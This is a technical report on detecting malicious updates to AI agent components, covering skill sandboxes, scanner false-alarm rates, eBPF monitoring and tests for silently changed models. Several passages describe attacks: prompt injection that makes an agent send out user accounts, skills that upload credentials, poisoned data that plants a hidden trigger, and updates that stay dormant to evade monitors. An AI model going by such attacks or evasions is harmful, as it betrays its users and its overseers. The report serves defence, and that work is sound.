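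Each audit of a long document took 113 seconds on average and cost 0.7 US cents in model fees, compared with 18 seconds and 0.5 cents for a code review. At these rates, auditing 10,000 updates once each would cost about $70 and take about 314 hours of machine time, or less than an hour a day over a year. Kan and colleagues consider the time and fees high for repeated checks, but they would become a problem only if testers repeated each audit many times with different inputs and settings to see more of the program's behaviour.

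#### Following data through a skill

The monitor was adapted from SkillDetonate, a system that Ji, Xu and colleagues built to test skills (*Cloak and Detonate*, 2026). An agent carries out the skill's instructions inside a sandbox, including any new instructions the skill produces while running. If the agent tries to read a sensitive file, such as one with access keys, it receives a unique marker instead of the contents. SkillDetonate follows the marker through files, programs and the model's context. It raises an alert if the marked data flows to a server not on an approved list, or if the skill writes outside its permitted folders.

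Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on laboratory-made skills in their original form and in two disguised forms. It detected 97% of the malicious skills and flagged 3 of 150 harmless ones, or 2%. Without the markers, it still detected 96% of the malicious skills but flagged 16% of the harmless ones. Harmless skills also read sensitive files and use the network, so neither action alone is suspicious. The markers show whether data from such a file reached an outside server. For the organisation with 10,000 updates a year, they would cut false alarms from about 1,600 to about 200.

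On 622 malicious skills from real marketplaces, the detection rate fell to 87%. In most of the misses, the agent read the malicious instruction but did not follow it, though a different model may do so. Other missed skills needed a server or an account that the sandbox lacked, and a few exceeded the 15-minute limit. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which describes another sandbox for skills, likewise warns that a run without malicious actions does not show that a skill is benign.

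#### Running the old and new versions

An update offers something that a new component lacks, namely an earlier version to compare it with. Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues (2026), in *Preflight*, used this to check Python packages:

1. Their program lists the functions of the package that the user's own application calls.
2. A language model writes a short test program that calls those functions.
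3. The test program runs in a sandbox, once with the old version of the package and once with the new one.
4. The system records each version's network connections, file changes, new processes and reads of sensitive settings.

If F(*v*) is the set of behaviours recorded for version *v*, the suspicious part is

```
F(new version) \ F(old version)
```

which means everything in the first set that is missing from the second. A package that has always contacted its publisher's server therefore raises no alarm when it does so again.

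In tests on real compromised releases, Preflight identified the malicious versions of Ultralytics, an image-recognition package, and of a small package called ctx, but only when the test program called the functions that the application used. Both packages looked clean when the test program merely imported them.

Preflight judged release 1.82.7 of LiteLLM malicious for an application that runs the package's proxy server and clean for one that uses only its client functions, which don't reach the malicious code. The clean verdict was correct for the second application, but a colleague who runs the proxy could not rely on it. Teams that share verdicts would have to check that their applications use the same parts of the package.

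In the fourth case, DurableTask, the researchers had no suitable earlier version. Preflight classified the package as malicious because it had contacted three addresses, but two of them belonged to the sandbox. Under Preflight's rules, a single finding of this kind would have produced a verdict of "suspicious". The source did contain code to download another program, so the alarm was justified, but the recorded behaviour was weaker evidence than the verdict implied.

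Preflight flagged none of 100 harmless packages, but its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, as with the model's reviews of readable code.

### How often scanners raise false alarms

Larger tests of scanners show that a high detection rate can easily mislead. For *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 1,300 small malicious tools, then planted malicious functions in 5,727 real tools. They ran six scanners on both sets and on 1,147 repositories of real tools that they presumed harmless.

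VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus products, raised no false alarms but missed nearly every malicious tool. Bandit, which searches Python code for insecure patterns, missed 65% of the small stand-alone tools that stole files but only 13% of the real tools with planted code that stole files. It also flagged more than half of the harmless repositories in every category. Hu and colleagues attribute part of the difference in missed tools to these false alarms, since Bandit would have flagged many of the real tools even without the planted code.

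The six scanners missed fewer malicious tools when a flag from any one of them was enough to count a tool as malicious, but this rule also flagged about two thirds of the harmless repositories. Two of the researchers examined 200 of the flagged tools and found no malicious behaviour.

Cisco's MCP Scanner flagged only 7 of the 1,147 harmless repositories, or 0.6%. It caught 80% to 90% of the planted functions that copied data to a server or a local file, but only 10% of those that searched for credentials without sending them anywhere. It caught none of the functions that inserted false records into an agent's memory. An alert from this scanner therefore deserves attention, but a clean scan is reassuring only for some kinds of attack.

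#### Scanners for skills

Skills are harder to scan because the evidence may be spread over several files. *MalSkills* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill whose instructions ask the agent to prepare a troubleshooting bundle. A configuration file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it. Each step could be part of legitimate troubleshooting. The paper's system, also called MalSkills, lists the sensitive operations in all the files and traces which data passes from one to the next. A language model then judges the whole chain.

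In a test on 100 malicious and 100 popular harmless skills from a real registry, MalSkills caught 92 of the malicious ones and flagged 5 of the harmless ones. Without the model's final judgement, it flagged 49 harmless skills, because fixed rules could not distinguish an ordinary installation command from a dangerous one. With other models, MalSkills caught between 70 and 95 of the malicious skills and flagged between 5 and 24 of the harmless ones. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) found a similar pattern in another scanner, where stronger models improved detection but false-positive rates varied widely. An organisation that changes the model behind its scanner should therefore measure its detection and false-positive rates again.

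The next table adds results from *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a larger collection of test skills. Its last column is the likelihood ratio of an alert.

| Scanner | Test | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillDetonate | Laboratory-made skills | 97% | 2% | 48 |
| MalSkills | 200 real skills | 92% | 5% | 18 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | The same 200 skills | 96% | 23% | 4 |
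| Skill-Sec-Scan | The same 200 skills | 40% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Cisco's scanner, local configuration | *MaliciousSkillBench* | 6.5% | 0.4% | 16 |
| SkillFortify | *MaliciousSkillBench* | 55% | 42% | 1.3 |

The tests used different skills, so only rows from the same test are directly comparable. In the set of 200 skills, Cisco's scanner found slightly more malicious skills than MalSkills, but its alerts were much weaker evidence that a skill was malicious. Skill-Sec-Scan flagged harmless skills more often than malicious ones. SkillFortify's ratio of 1.3 is consistent with its poor results in the update study.

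Combining scanners is difficult because they rarely agree. *After the Party* (2026) studied the registry for OpenClaw skills and found that at least one of three scanners had flagged 24,148 of 61,990 skills, but all three had flagged only 446. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found that 82% of the flagged skills in its sample had an alert from only one scanner. A team that blocked every flagged skill would lose a large part of the registry. If it blocked only the skills that all three scanners flagged, it would block very few, and neither study shows that those include most of the malicious skills.

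#### Scanners for packages

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 scanners on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 popular harmless npm software packages. Individual scanners caught 44% to 99% of the malicious packages, and 50% to 99.9% of their alerts were correct. The share of correct alerts would be far lower in daily use, because malicious packages are much rarer there than in the test, where they made up almost half of the packages.

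Guo and colleagues attribute most of the errors to the fact that malicious and harmless packages call the same functions. For example, the command that starts a build script can also give an attacker control of the machine, so a scanner that checks only for that command will either flag harmless packages or miss malicious ones. The best performer, IntelGuard, retrieves reports of known malware and asks a language model to compare the package with them. Another scanner that used the same model without these reports had a detection rate 49 percentage points lower.

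Scanners trained on old examples also perform worse on newer packages. One scanner's score fell from 87% on packages from 2021 to 39% on those from 2023. Guo and colleagues found that the malware had become simpler and looked more like ordinary code.

According to a survey of package registry operators cited in *CHASE* (2026), high false-positive rates are a major obstacle to automatic scanning. An organization can tolerate a higher rate if it has fewer packages to check. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes two 37-day trials of one detector. On PyPI, the detector examined 91,949 packages at a setting intended to flag 0.1% of harmless ones, and it produced about two false alarms a day. At a large software company that used 1,596 packages, a 10% setting produced 1.24 false alarms a day, few enough for the security team to check within minutes.

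The detector in *MalGuard* (2025) flagged 144 of 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI, and reviewers confirmed 113 of them as malicious. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were test packages that used suspicious functions without doing harm, and six were pranks.

These trials also suggest a rough base rate for malicious packages. The PyPI trial in *One Detector Fits All* found about 2.5 malicious packages a day, or 0.1% of those examined, and *MalGuard* found 0.18%. Both figures leave out malware that the detectors missed. They also include new packages from unknown publishers, so the share among updates to established packages is probably lower.

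### From laboratory attacks to real ones

When researchers create the attacks themselves, they know exactly what they planted. They can compare a tool with and without the malicious code, which is rarely possible with samples from the wild. A clear failure is also strong evidence, so if a reviewer cannot recognise three simple attacks after obfuscation, an organisation should not rely on it for obfuscated updates.

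A high detection rate is less informative because the researchers chose the attacks. Hu and colleagues divided their tools almost equally among 13 kinds of behaviour, including overloading a processor and slowing down replies. But of the 400 real malicious skills that Wang and colleagues confirmed with MalSkills, 90% stole data. Cisco's MCP Scanner is good at finding code that sends data away but poor at finding most of the other behaviours, so its average detection rate on Hu and colleagues' tools probably understates how well it detects typical attacks.

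Laboratory attacks also tend to work every time. Hu and colleagues placed their code where it would run whenever an agent called the tool, and the main updates in Kan and colleagues' study acted during every normal call. Real attacks may fail in a test because they depend on a server that has since disappeared or an account that the tester lacks. This partly explains why SkillDetonate's detection rate was ten percentage points lower on real skills.

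In other respects, real attacks are easier to detect. Guo and colleagues found that 80% of the npm malware they examined made no attempt at evasion. They attribute this to the lack of mandatory scanning before publication, so attackers might try harder to evade detection if scanning became routine. The results for obfuscated code therefore apply to careful attackers now, and perhaps to average attackers in the future.

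Collections of real malware are biased because they contain only what somebody has already discovered. Ji and colleagues avoided one large set of real skills when measuring detection because its labels came partly from existing detectors. When Wang and colleagues removed the part of MalSkills that searches for well-hidden operations, the tool caught only one fewer skill. They suspect that the known samples were too obvious to need that search.

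False-positive rates can also be lower in real use than in tests. MalSkills flagged 5% of the harmless skills in its test. When the researchers ran it on 150,108 skills from seven registries, it flagged 620, and manual review cleared 220 of these, or about 0.15% of all the skills scanned. A 5% rate would have produced about 7,500 false alarms. The harmless skills in the test were popular ones, and Guo and colleagues note that popular packages trigger more false alarms because they are larger and more varied. Organisations often install popular components too, so the rate they see may be closer to 5%.

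An organisation can measure its own false-positive rate without malware samples by running the check on the updates it adopted over the past year, nearly all of which will have been harmless, and counting the alerts. If 1,000 such updates produced no alerts, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%, a much tighter limit than any of the sandbox experiments provides.

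## Measuring whether an agent behaves differently after an update

A component that passed a sandbox trial can still do harm once an agent uses it on real files, accounts and tasks. Monitoring at that stage compares the agent's behaviour with a baseline of its normal behaviour recorded before the update. An organisation can monitor the host, the machine that runs the agent's programs, for the files they open, the other programs they start and the servers they contact. It can also monitor the model's answers, refusals, tool calls and their arguments, and the time and cost of each run. It needs to do both, because a package that steals keys leaves traces only on the host, while an altered tool description may leave none there.

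### Recording activity on the host

On Linux, a program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or contact a server. eBPF lets administrators attach small programs to these calls without changing the kernel or the monitored application. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that these programs are harder for a compromised agent to tamper with because they run inside the kernel. An attacker who gains control of the kernel can defeat them, and *Agent-Warden* (2026) assumes that the attacker does not have this control.

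AgentSight, an open-source monitor that Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe, combines host activity with the model's traffic:

1. An eBPF program records each new process and builds a tree of everything the agent started, directly or indirectly.
2. It records the files that these processes open, the commands they run and the servers they contact, and drops events from processes outside the tree.
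3. Another eBPF program attaches to the encryption library and copies the agent's traffic with the model in readable form.
4. A matching program links each reply from the model to the host events that followed. It uses the process tree, a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and any file names, addresses or commands that appear in both.
5. A second language model reads the combined trace and judges whether the actions fit the agent's task.

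Zheng and colleagues measured the monitor's overhead with Claude Code. Tasks took 3.4% longer when the agent studied a repository, 4.9% longer when it wrote code and 0.4% longer when it compiled a project, an average of 2.9%. They ran each task only three times with and without the monitor. The code-writing difference was 1.1 seconds on a 22.5-second task, so ordinary variation in the model's speed could account for part of it.

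In one AgentSight case study, an agent had to download and build a C project. The project's README file led to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second model flagged the actions as not fitting the task. The other two cases involved an agent that kept repeating a failing web search and a team of six agents that delayed one another by locking files. Three cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the study did not measure false alarms.

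The process tree starts with the agent, so it includes a local MCP server that the agent launches but not a package that a developer installs from an ordinary terminal. To catch code that runs during such an installation, an organisation has to record the installation processes too.

### Fixed rules for host activity

Many tools have a narrow purpose, so an organisation can list in advance the actions they have no reason to take. For example, the text cleaner in Kan and colleagues' experiments never needs to open a credentials file, so an alert is justified if it does so even once.

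| Signal | What the monitor records | Example of a rule | Harmless cause of an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network destination | Calls that open a connection | The invoice server may contact only the accounts database | The vendor moved its service |
| Read of a credential file | Calls that open a file | Only the deployment tool may open the cloud credentials | A text search opens every file in a folder |
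| New child process | Calls that start a program | The text cleaner may not start other programs | The new version uses a helper program |
| New start-up file | Calls that create or rename a file | No tool may write to folders whose contents run automatically | An installation adds a legitimate service |

Some monitors can also stop the actions they detect. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a rule for the eBPF tool Tetragon that terminates any process trying to open an access token in a sandbox that should contain none.

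Such rules can't take into account what the user wanted. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) points out that "send email" appears at the kernel level only as a network connection, and that encrypted content can't be read without further work. Rules therefore suit actions that are never acceptable for a given tool.

In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) measured how often rules of this kind interrupt harmless work. Their system, Tether, runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and keeps the result only if the system calls comply with the rules. It also tracks sensitive data, so if an agent copies a secret file into a status report, Tether treats the report as secret and blocks its upload. The researchers replayed 1,590 harmless runs of coding agents and 344 runs in which the agent also pursued a harmful task. They compared Tether with Auto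 Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a language model reviews each command.

| Monitor | Harmful runs stopped | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode with its default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's rules | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The 100% applies only to runs whose actions Tether could trace completely. The researchers left out runs that depended on background processes or databases. No rule about system calls can catch malicious code in a file that the agent may edit. The researchers also wrote a list of permitted files and addresses for every task, and an organisation would have to do the same. Auto Mode missed attacks inside scripts because the command line does not show what a script will do.

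Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected system files, for instance during a package installation. Another 17 came from searches that opened every file in a folder, and 7 from undeclared addresses. Exempting installations would remove some of these alarms, but malicious packages often act during installation. At a false alarm rate of 4.7%, an agent with 200 harmless runs a day would raise about nine false alarms.

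Rules work worst on files the agent has good reason to change, such as its memory and instructions. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 55 attacks against such files and on 60 harmless runs.

| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any changed file | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
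| Falco | Events that match fixed rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of six system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| Statistical baseline for each kind of work | Unusual size or timing of a write | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Decision tree | Several features of a write | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

Among the harmless runs, AIDE flagged all 32 in which the agent had changed its own files and no others, so its alert showed only that a file had changed. The last two detectors raised fewer false alarms but could not assess 32 of the attacks, such as those that deleted a file or changed its permissions. Chen and colleagues suggest making updates to these files a separate, authorised step. The monitor could then treat any other write to them as a violation.

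### Comparing the model's conduct before and after

The program that writes the prompt provenance log already records tool calls and their arguments. It can also store whether the model answered or refused, how long each call took, and how many tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) it used. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends getting a baseline from a frozen set of test cases that a team reruns whenever the model, a prompt or the document collection changes.

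A single changed result is weak evidence that an update changed an agent's behavior, because the same agent can pass a test in one run and fail it in the next (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. The paper takes this as a sign of a silent change in the provider's infrastructure, but ordinary variation between runs could also have caused the failure.

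*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of drift between versions *t* and *t* + 1:

```
D = Pr[ g_t(x) ≠ g_(t+1)(x) ]
```

Here *g* is the type of outcome for request *x*, such as an answer or a refusal, so *D* is the share of requests whose outcome type changes. An unchanged agent can also have a high *D*. If it refuses each request at random 10% of the time, two runs of the same version will disagree on an average of 18% of requests (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). A team should therefore first measure *D* between runs of the old version, then look for drift above that level after the update. *RADE* adds that drift is not necessarily a failure, since an update may improve the outcomes, and that *D* cannot detect a changed answer if its type stays the same.

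#### A two-sample test

A two-sample test determines whether the difference between two groups of runs is larger than chance would normally produce. Suppose an agent called `send_file` in 12 of 600 runs before an update (2%) and in 30 of 600 afterwards (5%). With *p* as the combined rate, here 3.5%, the test statistic is

```
z = (p_new − p_old) / √( p(1 − p) · (1/n_old + 1/n_new) )
  = 0.03 / 0.0106 ≈ 2.8
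```

At the usual 5% level, a difference is significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the update had changed nothing, a difference large enough to pass this test would appear in about one comparison in 20.

The team should decide on the number of runs beforehand. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5%, it needs approximately

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)] / (p_new − p_old)²
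```

runs of each version, which comes to about 590. Smaller changes need many more: about 1,900 runs of each version for a rise from 2% to 3.5%.

Testing more signals produces more false alarms. A team that tests 20 independent signals at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm after a harmless update. It can compensate by testing each at 0.25%, but the example would then require about 1,100 runs of each version.

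These runs can be expensive if the team makes them only for testing. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. That is consistent with a drop from 90% to 80% when the old rate is already known. If the team also has to measure the old rate, it needs more than 200 runs of each version. Bhardwaj puts complex runs at $5 to $15 each, so a suite of 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Simple agents cost far less to run. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents each.

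A sequential test can reduce the number of runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If the team knows the old rate is 2% and wants to detect a rise to 5%, it keeps a running score. Each run with the call adds ln(0.05/0.02) ≈ 0.92, and each run without it subtracts about 0.03. The team raises an alarm when the score reaches 2.77 and accepts the old rate when it falls to −1.56. Four calls within the first 32 runs would trigger the alarm, and 51 runs without a call would end the test. These limits allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the change. Bhardwaj reports that sequential testing cut the number of trials by 78%. Repeating an ordinary test every day until it reaches significance would produce far more false alarms than 5%.

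Whether a test detects a change also depends on what it measures. In Bhardwaj's experiments, comparing pass rates detected none of the behavioural changes, while comparing several features of each run, including tool use, had a detection power of 86%. Comparing success rates would also have missed Kan and colleagues' malicious updates.

### Detecting a changed model behind an API

Users can't hash a hosted model, so they have to look for changes in its replies. Providers change models without notice, sometimes by accident. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. The same year, Grok ran on the social network X with altered system prompts on three occasions. xAI and one of its executives blamed two of these alterations on rogue employees.

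Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a two-sample test on text. They collected replies to the same 25 prompts from a provider and from a trusted copy of the model. The similarity *k* of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token. With *a* and *a′* from the trusted copy and *b* and *b′* from the provider, the test estimates

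```
MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 · E[k(a, b)]
```

where E means the average. If both run the same model, replies from different sources are as similar as replies from one source, and the result is close to zero. With ten replies per prompt, the test detected changes such as compressed weights or hidden watermarks with a median power of 77.4%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which providers offer a model) differed from the Llama weights that Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1, which is cheap for one test but expensive for hourly monitoring.

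*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper test that sends only the letter "x" and requests a single token. Some providers return the token along with the probabilities of the most likely alternatives. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares their averages over many requests. It could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning (further training on new examples). However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities.

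*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs only the text of the replies. It searches for prompts where the top two candidates for the first token are almost exactly tied, so the reply varies even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick its most likely token. A small change to the model breaks the tie, and the replies become uniform. The method uses five such prompts, with three replies to each. An unchanged model will by chance give three matching replies to one such prompt in a quarter of cases, but to all five only about once in 1,000 tests.

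The next table compares the two methods with Gao and colleagues' test on deliberately altered models. The score is the probability that a method ranks a changed model above an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The costs assume hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The first two rows come from the 2025 study and the third from the 2026 study, which used more models and alterations.

| Method | Score | Cost per year |
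|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.67 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Tied prompts | 0.9 | $2.20 |

In more than four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints, the probability method found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Chauvin and colleagues set a high alarm threshold, 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, but could not confirm the changes because two providers declined to give details and two did not reply. The method with tied prompts found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. One matched a public notice that the provider Together AI had redirected a Mistral model to a different one. At these rates, an organisation using five endpoints would have a manageable number of changes to investigate, roughly 4 to 12 a year. Neither method can distinguish a new model from new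 hardware, let alone a malicious change from a harmless one.

#### Partial replacement and honest settings

A provider might replace the model for only some requests. Honest providers also change the replies when they choose their own temperatures, default prompts and repetition penalties. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the provider's replies with those of an authentic copy of the model on the auditor's own machine. *API-TAIL* (2026) recalibrated this test and Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate honest settings. With 200 requests, neither recalibrated test detected a provider that replaced 10% of replies.

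*API-TAIL* first adjusts for any shift that affects all replies, then counts the replies that are still very unlikely under the claimed model. It flagged at most 6.9% of audits on any of 26 honest endpoints. With 200 requests, its power to detect 10% replacement was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, but zero in one. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics processor. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights, so the method does not work for closed models such as Claude.

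For closed models, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask five questions with a fixed set of answers, such as picking a number at random. Models have characteristic favourites, and a chi-squared test compares how often each answer occurs:

```
χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected
```

With 50 replies to each question, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four models in the cost analysis, and each audit cost $0.003 to $0.048. These tests covered complete replacement. Miao and colleagues also found that a different system prompt or setting can make the audit flag the correct model, so an organisation should check for such changes before it accuses a provider.

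### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Suppose an updated agent leaks data only when a particular supplier's name appears, which happens in one run in 10,000. The chance of at least one leak in *m* runs is

```
1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^m
```

and it takes about 30,000 runs to reach 95%. The 590 runs in the earlier example would have less than a 6% chance of including one. If the supplier's name never appears in the test cases, no number of repetitions will help.

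Somebody also has to recognise the leak when it happens. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) derives a matching limit for false alarms, showing that one is at most *m* times as likely over *m* runs as in a single run. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% over 30,000 runs, a warning sign may appear by mistake in only about one harmless run in 600,000. A precise host rule might achieve this, but a judgement about whether a reply looks unusual almost certainly would not.

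Models can have triggers of this kind with no visible sign in their training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists came from a copy of the model with instructions to answer in German, and every request for a list mentioned the name Michael. None of the lists contained any German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists, from requests that did not mention Michael, and repeated the training. The resulting model answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if they mentioned Michael and none otherwise.

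Clarke and colleagues attribute this to the name and the task always occurring together in the first set, which gave the model no reason to connect German with the name. The clean examples showed the task without the name. In another experiment, clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% under a prompt from the training data but left it unchanged under an ordinary prompt. A team would have found the poisoned data nearly harmless if it tested that data alone, and would have found nothing wrong with the finished model if it tested without the trigger.

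The tests for changed models partly solve this problem, because fine-tuning usually shifts many of a model's outputs slightly, including those unrelated to the trigger. A model poisoned after the team recorded its baseline might therefore fail the comparison even if the tests never included the trigger. Neither Clarke and colleagues nor Chauvin and colleagues tested this. Clarke and colleagues used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adjusting a small set of added weights, and Chauvin and colleagues found LoRA updates much harder to detect than full fine-tuning. The comparison would find no change if the model was already poisoned when the team recorded the baseline.

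### Anomaly detection on agent traces

A two-sample test needs many runs, but an anomaly detector evaluates each run separately. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns the usual order and conditions of an agent's steps from earlier traces and flags deviations. *TrajAD* (2026) trains a language model to check the trace while the agent runs and can halt the agent before its next step.

Published scores for such detectors often don't show the number of false alarms. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) lists an F1 score above 0.94 for *TraceAegis*. F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alerts that are correct. On a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless runs, a detector that caught 94% of attacks and flagged 6% of harmless runs would score 0.94. Another detector on the list, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

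*StepShield* (2026) reports detection and false-alarm rates for two detectors of rogue agents. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones. A detector based on fixed patterns caught 86% and flagged 78%. In the test, 8.1% of runs were rogue. At that rate, 60% of the judge's alerts would be correct, compared with 8.9% of the pattern detector's, which is barely better than flagging runs at random.

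*StepShield* calls 8.1% a realistic base rate, but that rate is far too high for compromised components. If one run in 1,000 were malicious, only 1.7% of the judge's alerts would be correct. An organisation could still use the judge to rank runs for inspection, or to examine runs that a host rule has already flagged, but it should not let the judge block updates on its own.

### Separating harmless drift with a staged rollout

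An agent's behaviour can change in the week of an update for reasons unrelated to the update. In a staged rollout, the organisation uses the new version for a random share of runs and the old one for the rest, so most other causes affect both groups.

| Cause of drift | Comparison with last month | Comparison with the held-back version |
|---|---|---|
| The provider changes the model | Looks like an effect of the update | Affects both groups |
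| The team edits a prompt | Looks like an effect of the update | Affects both groups if both receive the edit |
| Users bring new kinds of tasks | Looks like an effect of the update | Random assignment spreads the tasks over both groups |
| Sampling produces different replies | Can cause a false alarm | Can cause a false alarm at the rate the test allows |
| The new version has a legitimate new feature | Causes a real difference | Causes a real difference |

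For the last cause, a person still needs to read the release notes and the changed code. To find out how often its tests raise false alarms, the organisation can split the old group in two and compare the halves, since any difference between them must come from chance. The old and new groups also need separate memories, because notes written by a compromised new version could otherwise change how the old one behaves.

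A small first stage protects more users but takes longer to produce evidence. If an organisation has 2,000 runs a day and uses the new version for 5% of them, collecting 590 runs takes about six days. In the `send_file` example, the agent would have made the call about 30 times by then. A host rule that forbids the destination would raise an alert at the first attempt. Some attacks, such as a package that steals keys during installation, need only one machine, so the first group should run without valuable credentials.

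An attacker can also program the new version to behave normally until the old one is gone. Keeping a small group on the old version for longer helps, but that group goes without security fixes. With remote MCP servers and hosted models, the operator decides whether an old version remains available. If it is unavailable, the organisation can only compare the new version with its earlier baseline and has to rule out the other causes of any difference one at a time.

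## Field data on pinning, exposure and malicious components

Integrity checks protect only the people who use them, and it is hard to observe how many do because installers compare hashes on the user's own machine. Registry download logs do show, however, that most installers that fetched one of the two malicious LiteLLM releases of 24 March 2026 were simply taking the newest version.

### Unpinned installations of LiteLLM

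PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute. The malicious releases had more than 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes, or about 780 a minute, which is 46% of the normal rate. The estimate assumes that total traffic during the attack was average, but the attack took place on a Tuesday, and if build servers are busier on weekdays, the true share was lower. The other installations did not necessarily use hashes, since a project that only capped the version number would also have stayed on an older release.

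FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* looked at packages instead of installations. It found 2,337 PyPI packages that list LiteLLM as a direct dependency and checked which LiteLLM versions each would accept. According to FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?*, the check used the requirements as they stood during the attack, before maintainers corrected them.

| LiteLLM versions that the package accepted | Packages | Open to the malicious releases |
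|---|---|---|
| Any version | 283 | Yes |
| Any version above a minimum | 1,388 | Yes |
| A range whose upper limit was above 1.82 | 383 | Yes |
| A range whose upper limit excluded 1.82 | 74 | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

The first three rows add up to 2,054 packages, or 88%. This figure gives a package with no users the same weight as a popular one, and it leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM only indirectly.

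Many of these packages may have had a lockfile, but a library's lockfile does not control what its users install. For example, a developer might publish a library that accepts LiteLLM 1.0 or later and keep a lockfile that names version 1.80. The developer's own builds use 1.80, but the lockfile stays in the repository. The published library carries only the requirement "1.0 or later", so a new user's installer picks the newest LiteLLM. By contrast, a team installs its own application from the application's lockfile, which also fixes the dependencies of every library the application uses.

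Library developers have good reason to accept a wide range of versions, because a Python environment holds only one version of each package, and two libraries that required different LiteLLM versions could not be installed together. The pin therefore belongs in the application. FutureSearch's download data are consistent with this. Downloads of safe versions came disproportionately from uv, whose users often have lockfiles, while pip accounted for 71% of downloads of release 1.82.8.

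### Two counts of the malicious downloads

| | FutureSearch | PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of the malicious releases | 46,996 | More than 119,000 |
| Period | 46 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Downloads per minute | About 1,020 | About 780 |

The counts differ mainly because the two organisations disagree about when PyPI quarantined the releases. FutureSearch, writing the day after the attack, put the quarantine at 11:25 UTC, 46 minutes after the first upload. In PyPI's timeline, the first user report did not arrive until 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI's longer period is more credible because it runs the registry and carried out the quarantine. FutureSearch therefore probably counted only the first part of the attack. Neither organisation explains why FutureSearch's count has a higher rate per minute.

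Neither number is a count of victims. FutureSearch's count includes 14,532 downloads of release 1.82.7, which did no harm unless a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. FutureSearch treats each of the 23,142 pip downloads of release 1.82.8 as an infected environment. But a build server that creates a fresh environment for every test may download the same package dozens of times, and some security scanners download packages without installing them. Download counts can also be too low, since a company's internal mirror can download a release once and pass it to hundreds of machines.

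### How common attestations are

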